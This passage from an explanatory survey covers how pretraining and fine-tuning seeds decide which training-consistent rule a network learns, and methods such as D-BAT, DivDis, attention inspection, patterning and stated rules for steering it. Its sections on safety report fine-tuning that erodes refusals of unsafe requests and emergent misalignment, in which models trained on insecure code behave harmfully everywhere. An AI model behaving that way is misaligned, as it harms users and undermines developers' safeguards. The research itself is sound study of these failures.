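The shares in the last row are calculated from the F statistics that D'Amour and colleagues report, which compare variation between the five pretrained networks with variation among fine-tunings of the same network. With 20 fine-tunings per network, each share is (F − 1)/(F + 19), where F is 9.66 for similarity and 7.91 for pronouns. The estimates are rough because there are only five pretrained networks. The 95% interval for the similarity task runs from about 10% to 80% under the usual assumptions, though the researchers doubt that these hold here.

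The weak rank correlations mean that a model can do well on either task without a strong gender shortcut. Still, every model had a positive correlation with the occupational statistics. The seed changed how strongly a model used the shortcut, but all the models used it to some extent because of something the runs shared, probably their training text.

The differences between models were also systematic. Among the 20 similarity models fine-tuned from one pretrained network, the main pattern of disagreement accounted for 22% of the variation in scores. The sentences at its extremes paired a gender with an occupation in which that gender is rare. Some models, but not others, treated "man" and "nurse" as close to a contradiction.

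The five pretrained networks differed before fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences to equally sensible alternatives, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. This was a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, although those six differed in size, architecture and training data.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the design with MNLI. Accuracy on HANS had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on ordinary pairs, and about 16% of the variance in HANS accuracy came from the pretraining seed, by the same formula. A model's HANS accuracy also did little to predict how it would handle spelling errors, antonyms or arithmetic. As with the image networks tested on sketches and unusual scenes, no single quality of robustness explains the results.

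### A lottery in pretraining

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the effect of the pretraining seed using small networks and an artificial task. They pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a string of characters, so a network had to learn the map from the statements. The runs differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band.

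The researchers then fine-tuned every network to give the angle between two line segments, each joining a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed cities from both groups. A network can fit the fine-tuning data with either a single map of the world or two maps that are not correctly placed relative to each other. Only the single map gives the right answers to the mixed questions.

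An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the correct angle. On ordinary held-out questions, the median network scored 89%. On mixed questions, scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Random guessing would score 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%. The researchers counted scores up to 20.5% as failures, because networks whose pretraining contained no statement linking the two groups could score as high as 20%. Of the 278 networks, 216 failed and 15 scored 30% or more.

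Pretraining loss predicted the outcome poorly. Its correlation with the score on mixed questions was −0.41, but the 27 networks with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15, about as many as a random choice would. To remove differences in loss, the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the networks again, each from the point where it first reached a common held-out loss. Scores still ranged from 8% to 45%.

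To compare the two seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the scores. This share is inflated because they chose the seven networks to span the whole range of results, including two from the top 5% (the best 15 networks). In a second experiment with 43 randomly chosen networks, each fine-tuned ten times, the share was 73.6%, which is the better estimate for a typical network.

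Both figures are well above the 26% to 30% for BERT's gender shortcuts. The artificial task may depend unusually heavily on what a network learned in pretraining, but five BERT networks are too few to show that the shares really differ. The fine-tuning seed also mattered for networks near the threshold, one of which scored anywhere from 9% to 31% depending on the order of the fine-tuning data.

Initial weights alone did not explain the good results. The researchers paired the initial weights of each of ten seeds with the data order of every other seed, which required 90 more pretraining runs. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order would do with other initial weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 36%, while the two seeds it came from had scored 30% and 25%.

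### Copying a representation from one network to another

Yang and Park attribute the differences to each network's representation of the cities, meaning the pattern of internal activations that a city's name produces. In one test of this, they added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations throughout training, and the average score on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they gave each city another city's coordinates instead, the score stayed at 17%, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not just from having a fixed label for each city.

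In another experiment, they copied the representation of a successful network, the teacher, into two networks that had failed. First they continued the ordinary pretraining of the failed network while adding the penalty

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the activation after the fifth layer for input x. This pulls the failed network's representation towards the teacher's. They then fine-tuned the network on the angle task with the penalty still in place. For comparison, they trained the same networks to match the teacher's predictions of the next character instead of its activations.

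| Treatment | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% |
| Matching the teacher's predictions | 7% | 7% |
| Matching the teacher's representation, then holding the network near its own new representation | 16% | 17% |
| Matching the teacher's representation in both stages | 28% | 27% |

Matching predictions brought the networks' outputs closer to the teacher's but did not improve their scores. This would be expected if the networks fit the pretraining data equally well. They already gave similar answers on that data, so copying those answers more exactly would not transfer what made the teacher different.

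None of 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold on networks whose pretraining never linked the two groups of cities. Adding the missing statements after pretraining also failed in all 25 runs. The method also worked on these networks, where copying in the representation of a network that had seen both groups together raised one network's score from 8% to 32%.

These experiments are good evidence that the representation affects the outcome, but they do not show which of its properties matters. Simple geometric measures of the representations barely correlated with the scores. The treated networks also scored well below both the teacher, which had scored at least 40%, and the networks that received the true coordinates.

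A network's own score was also a poor guide to its value as a teacher. Across 29 teachers, the improvement in the treated networks correlated at −0.21 with the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement was much more closely related to the teacher's score when a penalty kept its representation from changing quickly during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently damage a useful representation, so a failure on the mixed questions does not prove that pretraining produced a bad one.

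### The same test on Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They used ten pretraining seeds at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning text gave the city where each of 400 invented people lives and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also included the answer to the question "in which country does X live?". A model could memorise these 240 answers or learn to combine the two facts. The stress test used the same question for the other 160 people, for whom only combining the facts works.

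After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. The researchers then pulled the representations of weak seeds towards those of strong seeds during fine-tuning. As a control, they pulled each weak model towards its own original representation.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pulled towards its own representation | Pulled towards a strong seed's |
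|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 10 of 12 | 22% | 26% | 40% |
| 410M, first weak seed, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 28% | 34% to 42% | 47% to 56% |
| 410M, second weak seed, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 37% | 31% to 37% | 48% to 55% |

The ranges for the larger model cover two strong seeds, two layers and three penalty strengths. Copying helped only in deep layers. It helped little more than the control did at layer 2 of the smaller model and layer 16 of the larger one, and the larger model did worse than the control with a strong penalty in the middle layers. Matching the strong model's predictions again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the two models agreed on 92% to 96% of next words or word fragments.

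One of the two strong seeds in the larger model had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers chose it because it did well when a penalty limited changes to its representation. The Pythia results therefore support the claim that a representation can carry a useful ability from one seed to another, but give less support to the idea that the pretraining seed alone determines the result of ordinary fine-tuning. Both models are also far smaller than current commercial systems, which few developers could afford to pretrain ten times.

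### Safety and fairness after fine-tuning

Chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after developers fine-tune them on harmless examples. If the examples include no harmful requests, a model that keeps refusing them and one that stops can fit the data equally well. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the outcome depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the fine-tuned models on 440 unsafe requests.

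Fine-tuning made the models comply with more unsafe requests in all 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and sampling setting, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of this gap is probably noise. The models chose their words with some randomness, and on 440 requests, the highest and lowest of five equally harmful models could differ by about 5 points on average by chance alone. The 9-point gap was also the widest among the 40 combinations.

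The drop in refusals therefore comes mostly from this kind of fine-tuning and is shared across seeds, while the choice of seed has a smaller effect. The content of the examples mattered more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues kept the same questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama itself had written, the fine-tuned model was much less harmful than the one trained on the original answers.

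The seed can have a larger effect on how fairly a model treats different groups. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, the speech recognition study, also measured the difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Across every combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. Among Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by up to 4.68 points across six seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single model, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

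For differences by gender and age, however, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation. With 460 hours of clear speech as training data, the seed had a larger effect than compression on 23 of 30 fairness measures. After the researchers added 500 hours of more difficult recordings, it had a larger effect on only six. The extra recordings probably included cases that distinguish between rules that fit clear speech equally well, although the experiment changed both the amount and the variety of data. Training for three passes instead of one on the original 460 hours did not reduce the variation.

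### Narrow and general solutions

Fine-tuning can also leave open how widely a model should apply what it learns. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to many questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Every training example was a request for code, so the data fit at least two rules, a narrow one (write insecure code and otherwise behave as before) and a general one (behave badly everywhere).

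In emergent misalignment, the seed seems to matter less than a preference that the runs share. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, such as bad medical or risky financial advice, developed similar internal representations of misalignment. When they took a direction associated with misaligned answers from one model's activations and removed it from other fine-tuned models, those models gave far fewer misaligned answers. Separate runs would be unlikely to agree this closely if the choice between the rules were mostly arbitrary.

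The same group compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. To get the narrow one, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the subject of the training data. The model could then learn to give bad advice on that subject alone, which showed that it could represent the narrow rule. But the general solution reached a lower training loss, and its loss rose less when the researchers perturbed it.

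The two rules therefore prescribe the same behaviour on the training examples, but a real network reaches a different loss with each. The features of size 2 and 1 in the earlier linear example differ in a similar way. Pretraining may have given these models a general representation of harmful behaviour, which fine-tuning can strengthen with a small change, while limiting that behaviour to one subject takes more precision. The general solution's tolerance of perturbations also fits the LLC account.

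## Ways to make training choose the intended rule

When two rules fit the training data equally well, choosing between them requires information that the data lack. The most direct source is labelled examples on which the rules disagree. In the linear model with two weights, one such example moves the estimate further than any number of ordinary examples could. But developers may not know what the rival rule is, or may be unable to collect and label such examples. Researchers have therefore tried using unlabelled inputs, the internal activity of trained networks, a different mixture of training examples, and a written statement of the rule.

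### Training several models that must differ

Retraining with new seeds can miss the alternatives, because every seed may lead to the same shortcut. Teney and colleagues instead train several networks together and penalise them for being alike. For each training input x, they compute how a network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. This list of responses is the input gradient, ∇f(x). The penalty for two networks is

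cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)),

the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 0 if the gradients are at right angles and 1 if they point in the same or opposite directions.

In the linear example with two features, the input gradient is the pair of weights. The intended rule (1, 0) and the shortcut (0, 1) are at right angles, so they incur no penalty. But (0.7, 0.3) and (−0.75, 1.75), which also fit the training data perfectly, are at right angles too and incur no penalty either. The penalty makes the models differ, but it does not ensure that one of them follows the intended rule.

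An image has thousands of pixels, so each network can avoid the penalty by relying on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which real images vary. They estimate those directions from unlabelled images.

They tested the method on the four-picture collages, where standard training had produced a network that relied on the handwritten digit. The table shows accuracy when only one picture matches the label, using the best model for each picture.

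| Training | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty only, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning, 8 models | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Training on data where only that picture matches | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

The fine-tuning step drops both penalties and trains each network only on the parts of the image that it relies on more than the other networks do. After this step, a set of eight models includes, for each picture, one that comes close to the best achievable accuracy. However, the unlabelled images used for the second penalty included the test collages, in which the four pictures appear in every combination, so training used inputs on which the rules disagree.

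The results were good with 4 to 24 models and got worse with more. Teney and colleagues had estimated that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions, so there may have been no further distinct features to find. They propose measuring how underspecified a task is by the number of models that can satisfy the penalties.

On Camelyon17, they trained only a final linear classifier, using features from a network that others had trained. An ordinary classifier scored 68.4% at the test hospital. When they trained 12 classifiers with the penalties, the best averaged 81.6%, and fine-tuning and combining them raised this to 82.5%. The network had evidently extracted useful features that its own classifier ignored. But finding the best of the 12 requires labelled images from the new hospital, or someone who can recognise which features matter.

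Memory use grows in proportion to the number of models, though computing time grows more slowly because the models can share each batch of data.

### Using disagreement on unlabelled data

Two other methods compare the models' predictions instead of their gradients. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains models one after another. The first model is an ordinary one. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the second model minimises

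(loss on the labelled data) + α · (average of −log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)] over the unlabelled data).

Here p₁(0) is the probability that the first model assigns to label 0, and α sets the strength of the second term. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each sampled a label from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model assigns an unlabelled image a 90% probability of being a star. If the second model also assigns 90%, the image adds 1.71 to the average. If it assigns 10%, the image adds only 0.20. The second model therefore has to match the labels on the training data while disagreeing with the first model on the unlabelled data.

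Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on handwritten digits whose colour identified the digit perfectly during training. When they made the colours random, a normally trained model scored 12.3% accuracy and the best D-BAT model scored 90.2%.

The other method is DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). It trains one network with two or more classifiers on top of shared layers. Each classifier must fit the labelled data, and their answers on the unlabelled data should be statistically independent, so that one classifier's answer gives no information about another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to the shortcut still relies on the same feature.

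A person then selects a classifier. In most of the experiments, the researchers obtained labels for the 16 unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagreed most and kept the more accurate classifier. For images that paired a handwritten digit with a vehicle, one label was enough. Someone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could also choose without any new labels, because a map of the image regions that each classifier relied on showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

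Lee and colleagues also used a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matched the type of bird. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. Choosing in the same way between two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. Using labels to choose between candidates helps only if one of them follows the intended rule.

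Both methods also improved results on Camelyon17, where the features that distinguish the hospitals are not known in advance. DivDis reached 90.4% at the test hospital. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one, compared with 80.3% for ordinary training.

A training step in DivDis takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because the network processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch. D-BAT trains a complete new model for each alternative. The experiments used moderately sized image classifiers and, for DivDis, a text classifier, so they do not show whether either method works on large language models.

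### How the choice of unlabelled data can defeat these methods

If the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, D-BAT's second model can follow the shortcut on the training images and reverse its answers on the unlabelled ones. It then satisfies both parts of the objective without learning a new feature, a weakness that Pagliardini and colleagues point out. In one of their experiments, on images that paired a digit with a car or truck, D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images were like those in the test and 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Guessing would score 50%.

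Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and DivDis each work best with a particular kind of unlabelled data. Let r be the fraction of unlabelled inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule agree. Suppose there are two labels and the first D-BAT model follows the shortcut. A second model that contradicts the first on every unlabelled input is right on a fraction 1 − r of them. It therefore matches the intended rule perfectly when r = 0, but does no better than guessing when r = 0.5. DivDis instead encourages answers that are independent of the shortcut's. With balanced labels, such answers agree with the shortcut's half the time, as the intended rule's do when r = 0.5.

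The researchers confirmed this pattern on images that paired a digit with a vehicle or an item of clothing. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when r moved away from a method's best value. Developers cannot calculate r without knowing both rules' answers on the unlabelled data, so they may not know which method to use.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For N unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, there is always a set of 2N − 1 models that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half of the unlabelled inputs, and are each right on at most half. With 1,000 inputs, a developer could in principle train 1,999 diverse models and find none that does better than guessing. The proof assumes a network flexible enough to represent any labelling. In practice the methods work because networks are more likely to learn some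 labellings than others, so the result depends on whether the intended rule is among the likely ones.

The experiments support this. On two standard image datasets, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Training more models did not make up the difference. On the version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the bird type, D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five models.

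The best architecture also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues tested this in one experiment by changing only the unlabelled images given to D-BAT. They had found two shortcuts that agreed with the intended rule on all the training images, one suited to a simple fully connected network and the other to ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

| Unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
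|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the fully connected network's shortcut | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict ResNet-18's shortcut | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In both cases, the other network's shortcut was right on half of the unlabelled images, the value of r at which D-BAT fails.

All these comparisons assume that the best trained model is always selected, so the failures come from training rather than model selection.

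The training objective may also be at fault. Gradient descent cannot directly maximise the number of inputs on which two models disagree, because that number changes in jumps, so researchers use a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that optimising either of two published substitutes may not maximise actual disagreement, even with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. They note that D-BAT's version also has no formal guarantee. Their own substitute has one, and it found more disagreement than the existing ones in almost 80% of the cases they tested. They used it to estimate errors and detect harmful changes in the data, so it is still unknown whether it would find intended rules more often.

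### Reading the rule from attention patterns

If different seeds already lead to different rules, a developer could train several models and keep one that follows the intended rule. The developer would need a way to identify such a model. Li and colleagues tried to do this by looking only at how the models process strings like those used in training, on which the bracket-counting and nesting rules agree.

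Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track violations of the nesting rule, which are positions where the string up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones. A head counted if, at the end of the string, it gave every violating position more attention than every other position, or the reverse. It had to do this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule and so label most of the stress-test strings false.

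Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head followed the nesting rule. Only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so the test missed about a third of them. A network can check nesting in other ways, even with nearly uniform attention.

The researchers also compared the tracking heads with two other predictors. One used five general statistics about attention, such as the largest weight, and the other used only the model's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The table gives the AUC for models that the researchers had not used to fit the predictors.

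| Information used | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For training settings that had already been tried, the results of earlier models predicted the outcome better than looking inside the network did. Looking at the network's attention was more useful for new settings, where the training settings alone predicted the outcome little better than chance.

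Li and colleagues repeated the test on the 79 models that turn statements into questions. They looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the intended rule, and these made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 67% of the 79 models followed the rule, including about 40% of those without such a head. Choosing a model with such a head would therefore raise the chance of getting the intended rule only from about 67% to 76%.

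### Why a head can predict a rule that it does not implement

To test whether the tracking heads help implement the nesting rule, the researchers made attention uniform in all of a model's heads. Models in which some heads consistently favoured violations on the stress-test strings then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But most tracking heads were of another type, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching. These favour violations if the string's final position is a violation, and the other positions if it is not. Models with sign-matching heads followed the nesting rule more often after the change, which suggests that these heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule, even though their presence predicted it.

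Part of the explanation is that the stress-test strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the final position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore directs attention away from the violations, which are the evidence that the string is badly nested. But it can only do this if the network has already computed where the violations are, so the head is probably a sign of information that other parts of the network can use to apply the nesting rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

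In the question task, the same kind of intervention on the predictive heads changed accuracy on the distinguishing sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Those heads do not seem to implement the intended rule either, but they do not suppress it.

To use this method, a developer has to know both candidate rules and guess what traces they would leave. A developer who knows that much can often write an input on which the rules disagree and test the model on it. Inspecting attention is more useful when such inputs are hard to obtain. The analysis takes little compute, but training enough models to choose from may take a lot. Training all the bracket models took about 25 hours on one high-end GPU, and the largest had only about 153,000 parameters. The question models had 19 million. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder in larger models, where individual heads have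 less distinct roles and random variation between runs matters less.

### Changing the mixture of training examples

Wang and Murfet used the same bracket task to try to control which rule the models learn, with a method they call patterning. Since the LLC depends on the training distribution, they looked for training strings that would raise it more for one solution than for the other, which should make the second solution more likely.

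For each string x, they estimated how much a solution's LLC would change if x had slightly more weight in the training data. This quantity is the string's susceptibility, χ. To favour nesting over counting, the change in the weight of x should be roughly proportional to

χ_x(counting) − χ_x(nesting).

This simple form holds when the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated across strings and have the same overall size. A string gets more weight if it increases the complexity of the counting solution more than that of the nesting solution.

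Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, ranging from ones that counted to ones that checked nesting. Two kinds of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Their susceptibilities implied that adding more of them would raise the LLC of the nesting solution.
- "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for more of the string than opening ones, as in ")()))(". Their susceptibilities implied that adding more of them would raise the LLC of the counting solution.

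Both rules label all of these strings false. The researchers generated more strings of each kind, added them to the training data, and trained 100 three-layer models on each version. They also estimated the LLC of 15 existing models on the new data. A score of 0 on the stress test means a model counts, and a score of 1 means it checks nesting.

| Training data | Estimated LLC compared with the original data | Mean score |
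|---|---|---|
| Original | Not applicable | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Higher for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings had the predicted effect on the LLC, and all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also shifted the models in the predicted direction, but for a different reason. They were predicted to make counting more complex, but they made both solutions simpler, nesting more so than counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that susceptibilities, which describe the effect of very small changes to the data, may not be accurate for changes this large.

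The shift towards nesting was also much weaker. With a mean of 0.497, many models still do not follow the nesting rule, so a developer who wanted that rule would have to test each model. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to "almost nested" strings being rarer originally, so adding more of them changed the data more.

### Why strings that fit both rules can change the choice

The added strings would not change the odds between two fixed rules. But a different mixture of strings can change the LLCs of a network's solutions, even if the rules agree on every string in it. More strings from the original distribution would not change the LLCs.

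Changing the mixture of training examples only works if it affects the two solutions differently. In the linear model with two weights, both features have the same value in every ordinary example, so changing the mixture of those examples would not favour either weight. In the question experiments, however, the copied statements fit both question rules but still affected which one the models learned.

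The bracket results may have a simpler explanation. In an "almost equal" string, closing brackets often outnumber opening ones early on, so a network that detects this can reject the string without an exact count. In an "almost nested" string, no error appears until the last two brackets, so an exact final count is more useful. If this explains the results, a person could have chosen the strings without measuring susceptibilities. Comparing the strings chosen using susceptibilities with strings chosen by hand would show how much the measurements add.

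Patterning requires examples of trained models that follow each rule, which the researchers identified with the stress test. A developer with such a test could also separate the rules directly by adding a few of its labelled inputs to the training data. Patterning is therefore most useful when labels for those inputs are unavailable but some other method can identify what the models have learned. Most of the work is in training the initial models and sampling parameters around them.

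In the paper's largest model, a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find words and word fragments linked to the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that helps the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Giving these items zero weight in the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner. The method can therefore affect a known mechanism in a small language model, but the experiment did not involve a choice between rules that fit the training data equally well.

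### Stating the rule in words

Developers can sometimes describe the intended rule even when they have no examples that distinguish it from the shortcut. Gao and colleagues turned such descriptions into part of the training objective. Their main test was the arithmetic task in which the answer equals both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2.

They write two statements for the whole task. The positive one tells the model which number to use, and the negative one recommends the misleading alternative. The model sees each training example in three forms: alone, after the positive statement and after the negative one. If L₀, L₊ and L₋ are the losses on the correct answer in these three cases, training minimises

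L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The minus sign makes the model less likely to give the correct answer after the negative statement. A model that obeyed this statement would still get the training example right by using the wrong number, so the last term discourages that route. The statements do not mention adding or subtracting 2, which the model still has to learn from the examples.

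The researchers left both statements out of the test. The table shows how often the fine-tuned Llama model followed the intended rule on pairs where the two rules give different answers. It lists results for when the researchers wanted the model to use the first number, then for when they wanted it to use the second.

| Training method | First number intended | Second number intended |
|---|---|---|
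| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Positive statement before each example | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both statements in one instruction | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| All three forms, with L₋ added instead of subtracted | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| Full method | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The examples were the same in both columns, so the statements must account for the difference in the rule the model learned. Putting the positive statement before each example was not enough, perhaps because the model could fit the examples without using it. The fourth row differs from the full method only in the sign of L₋, so its lower scores are good evidence that subtracting this loss matters.

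The method also worked when the statements identified the numbers by language, with the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words. The model followed the intended rule in 96.8% of cases for the Chinese number and 97.4% for the English number. For the English number, adding L₋ instead of subtracting it did almost as well, at 96.3%, so the advantage of subtracting it varies with the wording.

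### Results on less artificial data

Gao and colleagues tried the method on two tasks where the data do contain evidence against the shortcut. In the first, a model had to choose a diagnosis for a synthetic medical case. Some cases included an early suggested diagnosis, which was right in 70% of these training examples but always misleading in the test. The positive statement was an instruction to treat suggestions as hypotheses, not as evidence.

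The full method raised accuracy on the misleading cases from 37.0% to 45.2%. A simpler method, putting the positive statement before each training example, achieved most of that gain, reaching 43.7%. The model trained with the full method scored 68.2% without the misleading suggestions, so they still lowered its accuracy by 23 points.

The second task was to recognise toxic comments, where words for particular groups can become a shortcut for toxicity. The researchers used comments that mentioned gender and measured macro F1, which averages a model's performance on toxic and non-toxic comments and has a maximum of 1. The method raised this score from 0.761 to 0.864 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.707 to 0.817 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a similar open-weight model. With a tenth of the training data, the method did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on all of it.

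The method requires someone to identify both the shortcut and the intended rule, and the model must already understand the statements. It needs no new labelled examples, but it processes each training example three times, so training takes roughly three times as much compute. The models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which makes them far larger than those in the attention and patterning experiments but still much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Of the three tests, only the arithmetic task has an exact tie between the shortcut and the intended rule, and its intended rule can be stated in one short sentence.
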